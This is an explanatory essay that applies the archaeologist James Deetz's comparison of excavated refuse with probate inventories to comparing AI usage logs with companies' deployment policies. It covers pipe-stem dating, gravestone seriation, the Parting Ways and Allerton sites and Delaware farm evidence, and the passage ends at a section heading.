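# Reading AI usage logs as James Deetz read refuse: actual use compared with documented policy

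## What did James Deetz do, and what would his method compare in AI?

James Deetz (1930–2000) was an American archaeologist who studied how ordinary people lived in the English colonies of North America. Much of his evidence came from the ground, including broken pottery, trash pits and the dark stains that rotted posts leave in soil. He also read the colonists' wills, court cases and lists of belongings, which did not always match the evidence from the ground.

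AI companies keep a similar pair of records. They write documents about what a system is for, what users may not do with it and how staff monitor it. They also store what users typed and how the system responded. When the documents and the stored records differ, what can we conclude about how people actually use the system?

Searches found no published study that applies Deetz by name to AI logs, so the application here is an argument that combines the archaeological literature with separate evidence about AI. People who analyse logs already take several of the same steps under other names. They "cluster" conversations much as an archaeologist sorts sherds by type, and they worry about "sampling bias" as an archaeologist worries about which refuse survived.

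### A career among pots and papers

Deetz came from Cumberland, Maryland, and entered Harvard in 1948 intending to become a doctor. According to Marley Brown's memorial essay *James Fanto Deetz, 1930–2000* (2004), he gave up that plan because of a good anthropology course and a bad chemistry grade. Brown was a former student and friend, so the essay describes Deetz warmly. During the Korean War the Air Force posted Deetz to Greenland, where he dug up an abandoned village to pass the time and plotted where the caribou bones lay. Danish officials protested to Washington because he had no permission to dig.

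Deetz's doctoral thesis, finished at Harvard in 1960, dealt with the pottery of the Arikara, a Native American people of the Missouri River. A fellow digger had once remarked that pots with certain designs seemed to cluster in particular lodges. Deetz coded the decoration on more than two thousand rim sherds, and students at MIT ran the data through a mainframe computer. Design features that had once occurred together did so less often over time. Deetz reasoned that daughters learned potting from their mothers, so this change meant that daughters had stopped settling near home. In the thesis, he also drew conclusions about how the Arikara reckoned kinship and descent. After the archaeologist Irving Rouse reviewed the manuscript, Deetz shifted the emphasis of the published version back to where people lived, which takes fewer steps to infer from the pots.

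Deetz came to colonial archaeology almost by accident. In 1959 Harry Hornblower, whose family had given the land for the outdoor museum Plimoth Plantation, was looking for an adviser on its Native American exhibits. Deetz took the job but spent most of his effort digging up the houses of Pilgrim families. He taught at Santa Barbara from 1960 and at Brown University from 1967, and he also worked at the museum until 1978, for most of that time as assistant director. The museum reconstructs the Pilgrim village as it stood in 1627. Deetz found it full of mannequins, rubber fish and cornmeal made of sawdust, and noticed that visitors spent about 45 seconds on each house. By the time he left, costumed interpreters were doing the village's daily work in front of the public.

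Deetz wrote his first textbook, *Invitation to Archaeology* (1967), in four weeks. It introduced his term "mental template", the idea in a maker's head of what a pot or a basket ought to look like. *In Small Things Forgotten* followed in 1977 and made him known outside the profession. He then moved to Berkeley, and from 1981 ran summer digs at Flowerdew Hundred, a Virginia plantation. In 1993 he published a book on the plantation's history from 1619 to 1864. A heavily revised edition of *In Small Things Forgotten* came out in 1996. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, the new sections paid more attention to women and African Americans.

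### Why dig when there are documents?

Historical archaeology, the field Deetz helped to establish, is the archaeology of people who also left written records, or whose neighbours did. In the 1977 edition, as quoted in LibreTexts' *Historical Archaeology*, Deetz defined the field by subject, as the study of the spread of European cultures across the world since the fifteenth century and their effect on indigenous peoples. That definition made influence seem to run only from Europeans to others. By 1996 he had added African American and Asian American archaeology as "integral components".

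Most people in the past wrote nothing, and even those who wrote a great deal seldom described how they ate dinner. The LibreTexts chapter lists Indigenous people, the poor, enslaved Africans, and many women and children as groups that written history mostly passed over. Yet for a long time archaeologists partly accepted that written records were enough, and treated digging at colonial sites as a service to historians who wanted a building located or a date confirmed.

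Refuse doesn't fully correct the bias of documents, though, because it has gaps too, and some of them are the same. People who owned little left little behind, so the poorest households can be as hard to find in a trash pit as in a court record.

Small, cheap things are useful evidence because everyone had them and nobody took care over what became of them. A family might hand down a silver cup for a century, but pottery breaks easily and its fragments last almost for ever, so it tends to enter the ground soon after someone buys it and stay there. Clay tobacco pipes are even more useful because English makers bored the stems narrower over the decades, so the width of the hole helps date a stem. At the Joseph Howland house near Plymouth, Deetz measured the holes with drill bits graded in sixty-fourths of an inch and used the results to divide some 75 years of occupation into three phases.

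*Residue* is what an activity leaves behind without anyone intending it as an account of that activity. The opposite is an *official account*, a record someone writes to tell others what exists, what happened or what should happen.

Deetz's favourite official account was the *probate inventory*. When a colonist died, appraisers listed the goods in the house with their values, so that a court could settle the estate. Thousands of these lists survive. Main and Lindert's *Colonial New England Probates, 1631-1776* draws on the records of 18,509 estates from Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Hampshire, with figures for debts, land and consumer goods. The title of Deetz's best-known book comes from an inventory taken in Plymouth in 1658, which the appraiser ended with the entry "In small things forgotten, eight shillings six pence". The archaeologist Michael Shanks, in *A journey round my father*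 (2024), calls the phrase a summary description. The appraiser used it to put a single price on the items too slight to list, which are roughly the items an archaeologist finds.

### Deetz kept reading the documents

*In Small Things Forgotten* ends with Deetz's best-known line, which a reader has copied out on the book's LibraryThing page: "Don't read what we have written; look at what we have done." Just before it, Deetz grants the written document a "proper and important place" and asks only that there also be a time for setting diaries, court records and inventories aside, so the line is not advice to throw the archives away. The book begins with short scenes from colonial and later American life, and a former student recalls on the Society for Historical Archaeology's website that one of the characters is an estate appraiser.

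His career fits the longer version. At Plimoth Plantation, the researcher who decided what furniture belonged in the houses used probate inventories as well as excavated finds. Deetz and the historian John Demos had the colony's population reconstructed person by person on punch cards. At Berkeley, one of his most popular classes taught students to analyse inventories, and by 1987 they had worked out how to tell from appraisers' room-by-room lists how families used their rooms. Brown's citation for the *J. C. Harrington Medal in Historical Archaeology* (1997) describes Deetz returning to probate records he had begun studying more than thirty years earlier. The resulting book, *The Times of Their Lives* (2000), written with Patricia Scott Deetz, draws on trial transcripts and wills as well as shards and spoons, according to Historic New England's catalogue entry. Many of the documents are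 now online in the *Plymouth Colony Archive Project*, which holds 135 probates, 24 wills and 14 texts of laws and court cases.

Deetz used written evidence and excavation to inform each other. He told Brown that he chose where to dig at the Howland site by starting next to a large stone with a commemorative bronze plaque. The excavation then gave him a chronology. At Parting Ways, a settlement near Plymouth where former slaves lived on land granted after their service in the Revolutionary War, the documents and the remains were both fragmentary, and he needed both to say much about the site.

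Deetz also read documents for things their writers did not mean to report. He noticed that estate records often list only one chair for a whole household. He took this as a sign of the father's standing, since one person had the chair and the rest sat on stools or on the floor. The inference depends on the appraisers having listed every chair, and they may not have, since they lumped items of little value together. Still, the example shows that the same document can be both an official account of a dead man's wealth and residue of how his family sat.

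Leland Ferguson thought it a mistake to assume that either the historical or the archaeological record is right when the two disagree. In his introduction to *Historical Archaeology and the Importance of Material Things* (1977), a set of conference papers that included one by Deetz, he called the records "different analogs of human behavior" and saw no reason to expect them to coincide. He was adapting a complaint that Deetz had made in 1970 about colleagues who treated the categories of ethnographers, who observe living people, as truer than their own. Much the same complaint applies to AI, because an analyst who sorts conversations only under the headings of a company's usage policy will have trouble finding any use that the policy's writers did not think of.

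### The two sides of the comparison in AI

Most AI systems that the public uses involve at least two organisations, each of which writes rules. A *developer* trains the underlying model, and an *operator* builds a product on it, such as a tutoring service or a shop's help desk. Sometimes one company does both.

*Deployment policy* here means all the documents in which a developer or operator states what an AI system is for, what people may not do with it and how staff supervise it. Four kinds matter most. A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities, the tests it went through and the risks the developer found. A behaviour specification describes how the model should act, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. Operators also have their own rules, often written as standing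 instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. For example, a furniture shop might instruct the chat assistant on its website to help with orders, deliveries and returns, and to pass complaints to a member of staff.

A *usage log* is the stored record of people's or programs' interactions with an AI system. The shop's log might record that a customer pasted in a landlord's letter at 11:40 p.m. and asked for a firm but polite reply, and that the assistant wrote one.

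An *incident trace* is the logs, messages, automatic flags and changed files that survive from an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Suppose the assistant promises a full refund on a sofa the customer bought two years ago. The trace would include the conversation, irritated messages among the support staff, and a line somebody added to the assistant's instructions the next morning. If the shop later published a statement about the incident, that would be an official account.

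Logs and traces correspond roughly to the trash pit, and deployment policy to the inventory and the statute book. The match is only rough because companies also produce records that belong partly to both categories, like the list with one chair.

Deetz was an archaeologist of things, but he probably would not have minded applying his method to a log made of words. In his paper for Ferguson's volume, which he opened with a request not to take it too seriously, he proposed to define material culture as whatever part of the physical environment people shape according to "culturally dictated plans". He included speech, because a speaker shapes air. He also joked that linguists might have made slower progress if they had been able to stack their words on tables like potsherds. A usage log comes close to making that possible, though if Deetz's joke is right, it might not help researchers.

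### What a disagreement could mean

The midnight letter shows that the assistant once helped with a tenancy dispute, while the shop's instructions cover orders, deliveries and returns. A single entry is not enough to establish that the system's real use differs from its documented use. The shop may know about such requests and not care. The instructions may say what the assistant should help with but leave open what it should refuse. The "customer" may also have been an employee testing the assistant after hours, which someone could check by looking at what else came from the same account that night.

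The meaning of a mismatch between the log and the policy depends on whether the policy is describing use or setting a rule. If the shop tells its investors that customers use the assistant for order enquiries, and half the log is about landlords, the shop's description is false. If the shop has a rule against such help, the rule still exists, and the same log shows that people do not follow it or that nobody enforces it. Plymouth had laws as well as inventories, and a court case over a broken law does not show that the law did not exist. Deployment policies mix descriptions and rules, often on one page, so the first step is to work out which each sentence is.

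How much of Deetz one borrows also matters, because his boldest claim about how people thought has held up less well than the rest. In a statement on the University of Virginia's *James Deetz* page, he favours a definition of culture as a mental construct that nobody can observe directly, only through the rituals, social arrangements and objects it produces. His boldest claim about such a construct was that a British intellectual blueprint, the "Georgian Order", came to structure the American colonial world, from houses to gravestones. According to the Powell's synopsis of a later essay collection inspired by the book, recent scholarship has substantially revised that claim, while the premise that everyday objects can reveal how people thought has become a basic tenet. Critics have also found smaller errors, including a remark that porcelain is unusual on sites from before 1800.

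The more modest part of Deetz's method is enough to start with for AI logs. An analyst can check whether people bring their landlords' letters to a furniture shop's assistant without a theory of the users' world view. The analyst needs to know which records survived, where they were and what was next to them, and then to compare this with what the shop wrote down. Deetz had a lot of practice at this kind of work, at sites ranging from a Pilgrim farmhouse that survived only as stains in the soil to cemeteries full of dated gravestones.

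## How did Deetz get from soil stains and potsherds to daily life?

The farmhouse that survived as stains in the soil belonged to Isaac Allerton, one of Plymouth Colony's financial agents, and stood in nearby Kingston. It is a good example of how Deetz worked, because he described both what his team found there and what he could only guess.

### The Allerton house, step by step

In 1972 a Kingston man was planning to build on a vacant plot. His architect, who knew something about seventeenth-century artefacts, found a few in a freshly ploughed garden and took them to Plimoth Plantation, where the staff recognised them as very early. In *Plymouth Colony Architecture*, Deetz attributes the discovery largely to luck. His team spent most of that summer digging.

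Years of ploughing had churned up the top foot of soil and destroyed anything shallow. Below that depth, the team found where four corner posts had stood, each perhaps eighteen inches square and sunk four feet into the ground. When a post rots or somebody pulls it out, the soil that fills the hole differs in colour from the soil around it, so a careful digger can trace the outline. The posts marked out a house of 20 by 22 feet with no cellar. At one end was a hearth of cobbles, about seven feet by three, blackened and cracked by heat. Deetz observed this floor plan directly, but he inferred the walls from how people built such houses elsewhere. He thought that lighter timbers had stood between the corner posts and held up walls of woven sticks and clay. Those timbers would have been too shallow to survive the plough, and he found no trace of them.

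A palisade, a fence of close-set poles about eight feet high, ran some three hundred feet south from the house and then stopped. It enclosed nothing, so Deetz concluded that Allerton never finished it. He didn't claim to know why. Perhaps the need for it had passed, or Allerton had tired of the job.

The palisade trench shows why archaeologists care about *context*, meaning where a find lay and what lay with it. Building debris and household rubbish filled the trench at regular intervals, so the poles must already have been gone when somebody tore down the buildings, around 1650. The rubbish next to the house was a mixture of pottery, food waste, pipes, glass and tools, but another clump was almost entirely redware, a coarse red earthenware. Deetz suggested that a dairy had stood beside that clump. If a later farmer had shovelled everything into one heap, the same sherds would still have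 dated the farm, but nobody could have used them to locate a dairy. The dairy is only a suggestion, because the team ran out of time to dig all the clumps fully.

Several kinds of object pointed to the same date. Most of the pipe stems dated from 1620–1650. The site also contained an early type of Cologne stoneware and a white sandy pottery that had gone out of use by the second half of the century. A coin and a lead seal from a bale of furs both came from the reign of James I, who died in 1625. The coin alone would have proved little, since people keep coins for decades. The owner's name came from documents, which place Allerton on this land in the 1630s, and not from anything Deetz reports finding in the ground.

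The cellar of a second house on the same spot cut through a corner of the first house's hearth. The cellar must have been dug after the hearth was built, so Deetz knew which house came first without dating either.

Deetz still had little to compare the first house with. No standing building in the area dates securely from the first half of the seventeenth century, and the house was the only direct evidence that the colonists built on posts set in holes. He found support in the history written by William Bradford, the colony's governor, which mentions a house at Manomet that lost its roof in the hurricane of 1635 and was left with "the posts still standing in the ground". The remark is more convincing because Bradford was describing a storm and had no reason to explain carpentry. It shows that Allerton's house was not unique, but not how common the type was.

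The next summer, the folklorist Henry Glassie directed the building of a full-size version at Plimoth Plantation, using only traditional tools and materials. According to *James Fanto Deetz, 1930–2000*, the replica inspired many similar efforts at other outdoor museums. A replica has to have walls, so a visitor would have had trouble telling which parts were based on excavated evidence and which were inferred.

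### Why some sites are easier to read than others

Deetz described a building's remains in terms of *visibility* and *focus*. Visibility is mainly how much material there is to observe, and focus is how clearly and unambiguously a feature can be read. The Allerton house had low visibility but sharp focus because its few traces fitted together in one obvious way. A house that several generations had extended might have high visibility but poor focus, with many walls cutting through one another and no clear plan.

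Deetz lists three things that affect both qualities: how long people lived in the building, how its builders constructed it, and how it came to an end. Long occupation usually adds material and blurs it. Cellars and deep posts help on both counts. A house that burned in place has sharper focus than one that people moved or dismantled. He gives this as a general rule without much explanation, but the reason seems plain enough. People who take a house apart carry off whatever is useful and disturb the rest, whereas a fire can leave the remains lying where they fell. (Incidents involving AI systems may preserve records in a similar way.)

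The worst case his team met was Edward Winslow's first house in Marshfield. As at Kingston, random finds from a vegetable garden had shown that the site was early. Six weeks of careful digging then produced only as many artefacts as a person could hold in two hands, and a red smear of decayed brick where the chimney had probably stood. Deetz thought somebody had systematically dismantled the house for its materials. The Winslows had built a grander house beside it, and that site yielded a very rich collection. Someone judging only by the quantity of finds might think the family had hardly used the first house.

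Burning isn't essential, however. The site Deetz rated highest for both focus and visibility was a whalers' tavern, fifty feet by thirty, on Great Island in Wellfleet, on Cape Cod. Its owners removed it, whole or in pieces, in about 1735. Conditions there were unusually favorable. The island is a huge sand dune with no natural stone, so the builders must have brought every stone on the site, and nobody built there again for two centuries.

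Even wall plaster helped Deetz work out how the tavern's walls, which no longer existed, had been built. The team recovered thousands of pieces, and almost every one carried an imprint of the wall behind it. The imprints showed thin wooden laths and, between them, the grain of upright planks. If the builders had nailed the laths to separate studs, the wet plaster would have squeezed through the gaps without meeting a surface. A whale's neck bone made into a chopping block lay on the floor of one cellar, which fitted Deetz's view that the cellar was for food. He could not tell whether the tavern had one storey or two.

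Deetz wrote that for every dig like Allerton's, ten others produced a muddle of disturbed stones and half-preserved cellars. Knowledge of the colony's first houses therefore depends on the few sites that happened to survive well.

A usage log can also have high visibility but poor focus. Suppose the furniture shop from the previous section kept a full year of conversations but rewrote its assistant's instructions every month and never recorded when. An analyst would have plenty of text but no easy way to tell which instructions applied to a given conversation. A week of records under one known set of instructions might be more useful.

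### Dating a site from pipe stems

The pipe stems that helped to date Allerton's house are worth a closer look, because other archaeologists have measured how well the technique works. In 1954 J. C. Harrington used drill bits to measure the holes in 330 stem fragments from Jamestown and Colonial Williamsburg in Virginia. The commonest width was 8/64 of an inch in 1620–1650, 7/64 in 1650–1680, 6/64 in 1680–1710, 5/64 in 1710–1750 and 4/64 in 1750–1800. In 1962 Lewis Binford fitted a straight line to Harrington's figures:

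year = 1931.85 − 38.26 × mean bore in 64ths of an inch

If a pit contains twenty pipe stems, five with bores of 8/64 inch, ten of 7/64 and five of 6/64, the mean bore is 7/64 inch. Multiplying 38.26 by 7 gives 267.82, and subtracting that from 1931.85 gives a date of about 1664, close to the middle of Harrington's second period. An error of a tenth of a sixty-fourth of an inch in the mean changes the date by nearly four years.

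Binford set four conditions. The stems must date from before 1780, the sample must be random, it must represent the whole site, and people must have discarded pipes there at a constant rate. The last condition is easy to break. Suppose ten of the twenty stems have bores of 8/64 inch and the other ten have bores of 6/64, because one family lived there in the 1630s and another in the 1690s. The mean is still 7/64 and the formula still gives 1664, when the house may have stood empty. Deetz avoided this error at the Joseph Howland house by paying attention to the two peaks in the distribution of bores, according to *James Fanto Deetz, 1930–2000*.

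McMillan (2016), in *An Evaluation of Tobacco Pipe Stem Dating Formulas*, tested Binford's formula on 19,404 stems from 69 sealed pits, wells, cellars and similar features that excavators had already dated by other means. The formula missed the midpoint of the excavator's date range by an average of 21 years, and its result fell inside the range only 32% of the time. The test was hard because most of the features had been in use for less than thirty years and the excavators' own dates were partly estimates. A curved formula that Robert Heighton and Kathleen Deagan published in 1972 did somewhat better, with an average miss of 17 years and 45% of its results inside the range. For a mean bore of 7, it gives a date of about 1682, which is 18 years later than Binford's formula gives for the same stems.

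Large samples made the dates more accurate. In the three features with more than a thousand pipe stems, Binford's formula was off by only four years on average. None of the formulas was much use for the second half of the eighteenth century. Earlier studies ranked the formulas differently. McMillan describes a study at Port Royal in Jamaica, where an earthquake in 1692 provides a firm end date. Binford's formula was often off by less than ten years there, while Heighton and Deagan's was consistently off by twenty.

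These errors have little effect on the date of the Allerton house, because Deetz relied on Harrington's broad period of 1620–1650 and then looked for pottery that agreed with it.

### Gravestones as a test of the method

Pipe stems can date a deposit because we know from other evidence when their bores changed. Archaeologists lack such dates for most kinds of object, so they often use *frequency seriation*, which orders deposits by how common each style is in them. It assumes that a style starts out rare, grows popular and then fades, so a graph of its popularity over time has a single peak and looks like a lens. If a fading type makes up 80%, 50% and 10% of the pottery in three undated pits, seriation puts the pits in that order, from oldest to newest. If nobody knew the type was fading, the order could be reversed, and archaeologists would need other evidence, such as a coin or a layer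 of soil, to settle the direction. They can't use undated pits to check the assumption, because they have already used it to arrange them.

In 1963, while teaching summer school at Harvard, Deetz found a way to test seriation's assumption that styles rise and fall. He was in a cemetery in Concord, Massachusetts, with his teaching assistant, Edwin Dethlefsen, who pointed out that the carvings on the stones seemed to change with time. Gravestones suited the test because they have dates on them. According to Archaeology Magazine, they also tend to stay near where people first put them up, and their designs are complex enough for variations to be easy to recognise. Deetz called the work "experimental historical archaeology".

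Gravestones in eastern Massachusetts passed the test fairly well. The earliest common design was the death's head, a winged skull. Cherubs followed, and then an urn under a willow tree. In Stoneham, north of Boston, each design rose to a single peak in popularity and then declined.

Dethlefsen and Deetz (1966), in *Death's Heads, Cherubs, and Willow Trees*, found that gravestone cherubs appeared first in Cambridge, among an urban class that was quick to try new things. They never became very common there, but outlying districts adopted them rapidly. Two cemeteries could therefore have very different shares of cherubs in the same decade, and an archaeologist who assumed that equal shares meant equal dates would misdate them. Carvers who copied a design imperfectly also started local styles. For a while Deetz thought that the effect of an observer's position on seriation might follow a law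 from physics, like the Doppler effect, which makes a passing siren seem to drop in pitch, but he later gave up the idea.

To explain why the designs changed, the same study argued that the death's heads reflected Puritan attitudes to death and that the cherubs, willows and urns marked the breakdown of those values. The wording on the stones offers some support, because it seems to shift attention from the corpse to the person. In Protestant New England, according to teaching notes from Reed College, inscriptions often changed over the eighteenth century from "Here lies" to "Here lies the body of" and then to "in memory of".

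*Eighteenth Century Gravestone Iconographic Changes* (2018), a study of the stones at Christ Church in Shrewsbury, New Jersey, offers another explanation, which gives more weight to fashion, social status and consumer taste, including the curves and natural forms of the Rococo style. Evidence from a New Jersey churchyard can't establish what Puritans in Massachusetts believed. The carved dates worked well for testing seriation, but they don't help anyone choose between the two explanations, because both predict skulls first and cherubs later.

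### From dinner plates to a "Georgian" mind

Deetz took a similar step with crockery, but made a much larger claim. In the early 1970s he dug behind a shoe shop on Leyden Street in Plymouth, hoping to find traces of the Pilgrims. He found hardly any, but he did find privy pits full of refuse, one each from 1760, 1800 and 1835. The 1835 pit contained a great many plates and chamber pots.

Deetz inferred a change in *foodways*, the habits by which people obtain, cook, serve and eat food. Earlier households had shared dishes, but later each person had their own plate and chamber pot. He connected this with other changes, including matching tableware and symmetrical houses, and explained them all by the "Georgian Order", with its emphasis on balance and individual separateness. He divided New England's material culture into three periods, 1620–1660, 1660–1760 and 1760–1835, each with its own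 cultural system.

Steven Pendery and Marley Brown, who dug around Plymouth as Deetz's students, reviewed the town's ceramics in 2017 for Chipstone, a foundation that publishes research on pottery. They point to a white saltcellar linked to a *Mayflower* family, of a kind used at elaborate formal meals. To them, it shows that shared and individual use of tableware already coexisted in the seventeenth century. They also suspect that some wealthy Plymouth households had matching sets a century before the Georgian period, and that counting sherds has hidden this. A plate that breaks into forty pieces is counted forty times unless the archaeologist works out how many vessels the sherds came from.

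*Ordinary and Poor People in 18th-Century Delaware* (Bedell and Scharfenberger 2000) provides a broader test, using three farms, two run by ordinary owners and one probably by poor tenants. Bedell and Scharfenberger ask whether people who lived in log cabins long after the rich had moved into Georgian houses had missed the Renaissance.

If a new way of thinking had reordered everyday life, the houses should show signs of it. Archaeologists had not found a true Georgian house, with a central passage and a chimney at each end, at any excavated eighteenth-century site in Delaware. Most of the houses they found had one or two rooms. Georgian houses still stand in the state, but they were expensive, so the surviving buildings make people's living conditions look better than they were. Even among the brick houses built in Kent County between 1740 and 1776, only about half had the full Georgian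 plan.

The farmyards were just as old-fashioned. At Augustine Creek South, the farm of a weaver named Samuel Mahoe and his wife Henrietta, sheds stood on both sides of the house, and it is hard even to guess which side was the front. Visitors from the road would have walked past shallow pits of kitchen waste and animal bones. The families chopped their beef and pork into large chunks with a cleaver and ate every part of the animal. They owned many small bowls, which suggests they ate porridge and stew.

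Yet they drank tea. Of the 309 ceramic vessels identified at the Mahoes' farm, 80 were for tea, as were 70 of the 405 at the farm of Thomas Dawson, whose whole estate was worth £54. Dawson's tea vessels included a teapot or cream jug by the Elers brothers, among the finest English pottery a colonist could buy. The Dawsons also had table knives with rounded ends. Older knives had points for spearing food, so a person with a rounded one needed a fork and had to know how to use it. But the Dawsons' house had so little window glass that only one window may have been glazed.

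These households evidently took up some new habits and ignored others, which is a problem for a theory that treats tea sets, house plans and farmyards as products of one mental pattern. Poverty may explain the houses, since a poor farmer who admired symmetry could have afforded a teacup but not a mansion. It explains the yards less well, because lining up a fence or throwing the rubbish out at the back costs little.

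### Parting Ways

The most disputed of Deetz's interpretations concerns Parting Ways, a veterans' settlement near Plymouth founded by four Black families, where he began digging in 1975. One house foundation reminded him of the "shotgun" house, a narrow African American form with its rooms in a row, and he also compared the buildings with Yoruba houses in West Africa. The houses seemed to be clustered, whereas English settlers would have spread theirs out. Two large earthenware jars found broken on a cellar floor were unlike anything archaeologists had found in New England. The residents had chopped their meat bones, while their white neighbours sawed theirs. Deetz concluded "that an African mind-set was at work" (quoted in Historical Digression's *Early African-American Settlement at “Parting Ways,” Plymouth*).

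Karen Hutchins, who also publishes as Hutchins-Keim, re-examined the finds in *Revisiting Parting Ways Forty Years Later* (2015). She explains that the original interpretation assigned all of the nearly 30,000 artefacts to the Black community. Several white families had lived on the site in the middle of the eighteenth century, so some of the older pottery could have been theirs. No field notes survive with the collection, and the diggers had not separated much of the site by soil layer. Hutchins had to reconstruct the excavation from the log of artefact bags, the labels on the objects, the site maps and the results of a further dig in 1989. She was able to assign most of the artefacts, but the original team had made context, which had been so useful in Allerton's trench, much harder to recover.

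Later research also weakened the case for African influence on the houses. Historical Digression summarises a 2015 article in which Hutchins-Keim showed that a white settler, Seth Fuller, had built one of the excavated houses. Plato Turner, one of the four veterans, bought it in 1779. Anyone who reads its floor plan as African has to explain why a white man laid it out. The other house, which Turner's son probably built around 1830, was entirely consistent with white New Englanders' houses of the time.

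Deetz also had an incomplete map of the settlement when he argued from the clustering of its houses. Kelly (2025) reports in *Where No Deetz Has Gone Before* that Deetz wrote about all four families but identified only the Turners' house site. Archaeologists have now found the Goodwin family's home outside the area he surveyed.

The chopped bones are weak evidence as well. The Mahoes, who were Huguenots (French Protestants), also chopped theirs, and Bedell and Scharfenberger treat the practice as thoroughly European. Deetz was comparing Parting Ways with its neighbours at a later date, so the contrast may have been real, but it could mean only that poorer households kept to an older way of cutting meat.

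The jars are the best part of Deetz's case. They were most likely made in the Caribbean, and the Chipstone survey identifies them as sugar jars, but his former students defend his work on them because it led him to ask whether archaeologists could recognise African traditions at places where enslaved people and their descendants had lived. That question is still central to the archaeology of the African diaspora. It also led Deetz to argue, about a decade later, that enslaved Africans had made a type of Virginia pottery that archaeologists had credited to Native Americans. Hutchins-Keim adds that some scholars cited his work on Parting Ways with more confidence than he had intended. This is a good defence of Deetz as a researcher, but it isn't evidence that the shotgun house was African.

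Later work on the settlement starts from what its residents did. Hutchins (2016), in *An Archaeology of Homeplace at the Parting Ways*, looks at cooking, meals, tea and chores as ways freed people built a home and strengthened their ties to one another. Of the 54 African Americans in Plymouth in 1790, only 13 lived outside white households, all of them at Parting Ways. This is considerable evidence of their independence, whatever shape their houses were.

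### Why practice is safer ground than belief

Deetz's conclusions about people's behavior have generally lasted better than his conclusions about their thinking. One exception is his interpretation of the foundations of Myles Standish's house in Duxbury, sixty feet by fifteen, as a rare type of "long house". Heitert (2020) notes in *The Archaeological "Exceptionalism" of the Seventeenth Century* that he had changed this interpretation by 2000.

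These mistakes differ partly in how researchers can discover them. When archaeologists dug Thomas Dawson's cellar in Delaware, they found a band of clay around the edge and took it for the trench in which the builders had laid the wall. They kept digging and reached a strip of brown loam along the bottom, the remains of wooden beams. Nobody would have put beams there in such a trench, so the clay had to be the wall itself. Further digging corrected the mistake, much as it turned up the Goodwins' house at Parting Ways. But finding more cherubs would not show what a cherub meant to the family that paid for it. A researcher would need other evidence for that, such as letters or diaries, and most of the people Deetz cared about left none.

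Inferring what people believed also requires an extra premise. A fork and a round-ended knife are good evidence that somebody at the Dawsons' table ate with a fork. To conclude that the family had a new idea of the individual, we also have to rule out that they wanted to impress the neighbours or just liked the knives.

The same caution applies to the customer who asked the furniture shop's assistant for a letter to a landlord. The log can show what the customer asked for, when, and whether a second draft followed, but not whether anyone sent the letter. Inferring that the customer trusted the assistant more than a lawyer goes even further beyond the log, since the customer may have been unable to afford a lawyer, or may already have had the chat open to ask about a sofa.

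## How far do refuse and written accounts disagree?

Deetz compared one site at a time with whatever papers survived for it. A researcher needs many inventories and many excavated houses from the same place and period to find out how often the two kinds of evidence disagree, and in which direction. Delaware has both, partly because the state's transportation department paid archaeologists to dig before it built a new highway.

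John Bedell, who helped dig several of the farms, compared the two sources in *Archaeology and Probate Inventories in the Study of Eighteenth-Century Life* (2000). He found that neither alone gives a complete account of what people owned.

### What the appraisers left out

Excavations often turn up drinking glasses, though inventories seldom list them. *The Existing Archaeological Record*, a survey of excavated farms and houses for Delaware's transportation department, compares the glass from seven Delaware collections. Six included drinking glasses, and the seventh had two unidentified pieces that probably came from drinking glasses. The survey calls this discrepancy an important discovery about the limits of inventories. It cites a report on Thomas Dawson's farm in which Bedell and his colleagues discuss 160 inventories from Kent County.

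Excavators found peach pits at eight of the ten sites where they looked for plant remains, while only about 10% of the Orphans' Court's assessments of farms mention a peach orchard. The two figures don't quite conflict, because a family could eat peaches from a couple of trees that no assessor would call an orchard.

Omissions also make percentages hard to read. Imagine that 67% of the inventories from one decade list pottery. It is tempting to take that as the share of families who owned any, but it is really the product of two shares:

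share of inventories listing pottery = share of households owning it × share of owners whose appraisers listed it

Suppose that 95% of households owned earthenware in both the 1740s and the 1760s. If appraisers listed it separately for 40% of owners in the 1740s and 70% in the 1760s, it would appear in 38% of the earlier inventories and about 67% of the later ones. A historian who saw only those totals might report that ownership had nearly doubled, when appraisers had simply recorded earthenware more often. Appraisers might have had good reason to do so, since a set of imported teacups is more worth listing than an old milk pan. Historians still argue about whether the eighteenth century saw a "consumer revolution", so it matters whether more households owned these goods or appraisers listed them more often.

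Excavation can help check written accounts. Suppose archaeologists dig ten farms from the 1760s and find pottery at every one. If only 67% of households had owned pottery, the chance that ten picked at random all owned it would be less than 2%. Excavated households aren't a random sample, though. Archaeologists in Delaware rely on scattered sherds to date farms and work out how far they extended, so they could easily miss a family that owned no pottery. The ten finds would be good evidence that the true share was above 67%, but they couldn't show that it was 100%.

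Some appraisers did list cheap pottery. Seiter and Albert's *Bung Borers and Butter Pots* compares the finds from a farm in Oxford, Maryland, with the 1723 inventory of its owner, Richard Coward, a merchant and sea captain. The inventory ranges from small earthenware butter pots to fine bay riding horses. Because some appraisers listed cheap pottery and others did not, a historian cannot assume that inventories omit it consistently.

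### What never reached the ground

Linen, books and pewter tableware appear only in written records, because cloth and books rot, and people could melt down worn pewter and cast it again. These losses are serious because families spent far more on clothing than on ceramics, yet archaeologists usually have to judge clothing from its buttons and buckles.

Tools are nearly as scarce. At one farm near Odessa, Delaware, the excavators recovered more than 35,000 artefacts, but only 20 were identifiable tools or parts of tools. Nobody has found a ploughshare at any Delaware farm site, although grain was the farmers' main crop. People oiled, sharpened and repaired metal tools for decades, and probably took the most care of the ones they needed most. According to the survey, the tools in the ground may therefore not reflect a farm's chief activities.

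Plant remains are just as misleading. Archaeologists look for them by flotation, stirring soil into water so that light material such as charred seeds rises to the top. They have found corn at most of the sites and wheat at a few, but none of the rye, barley, oats or buckwheat that the inventories also mention. They have found no apple seeds, although cider was one of the main drinks, and no flax seeds, although flax was a nearly universal crop.

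These gaps matter little where documents can fill them. No one doubts, for example, that Delaware's farmers ploughed their land to grow wheat. Kitchen gardens are harder to study because the written records also describe them poorly. We know that most rural families had a garden, but not what they grew in it.

In one case the bones contradict a reported custom. Many writers on colonial farming state that families slaughtered most of the year's pigs at once in November. If so, the pigs in the refuse should have died at about the same age. At the two farms with enough bone to tell, most had died between nine and eighteen months old, but some were under six months and others were two years old. DelDOT suggests that the November slaughter was an ideal or an important tradition, and that people also killed pigs through the year as they needed meat. Evidence from two farms is thin, but this kind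 of evidence would be useful for studying any rule, because a rule may be real even if people do not always follow it.

### Thomas Dawson's house on paper and in the ground

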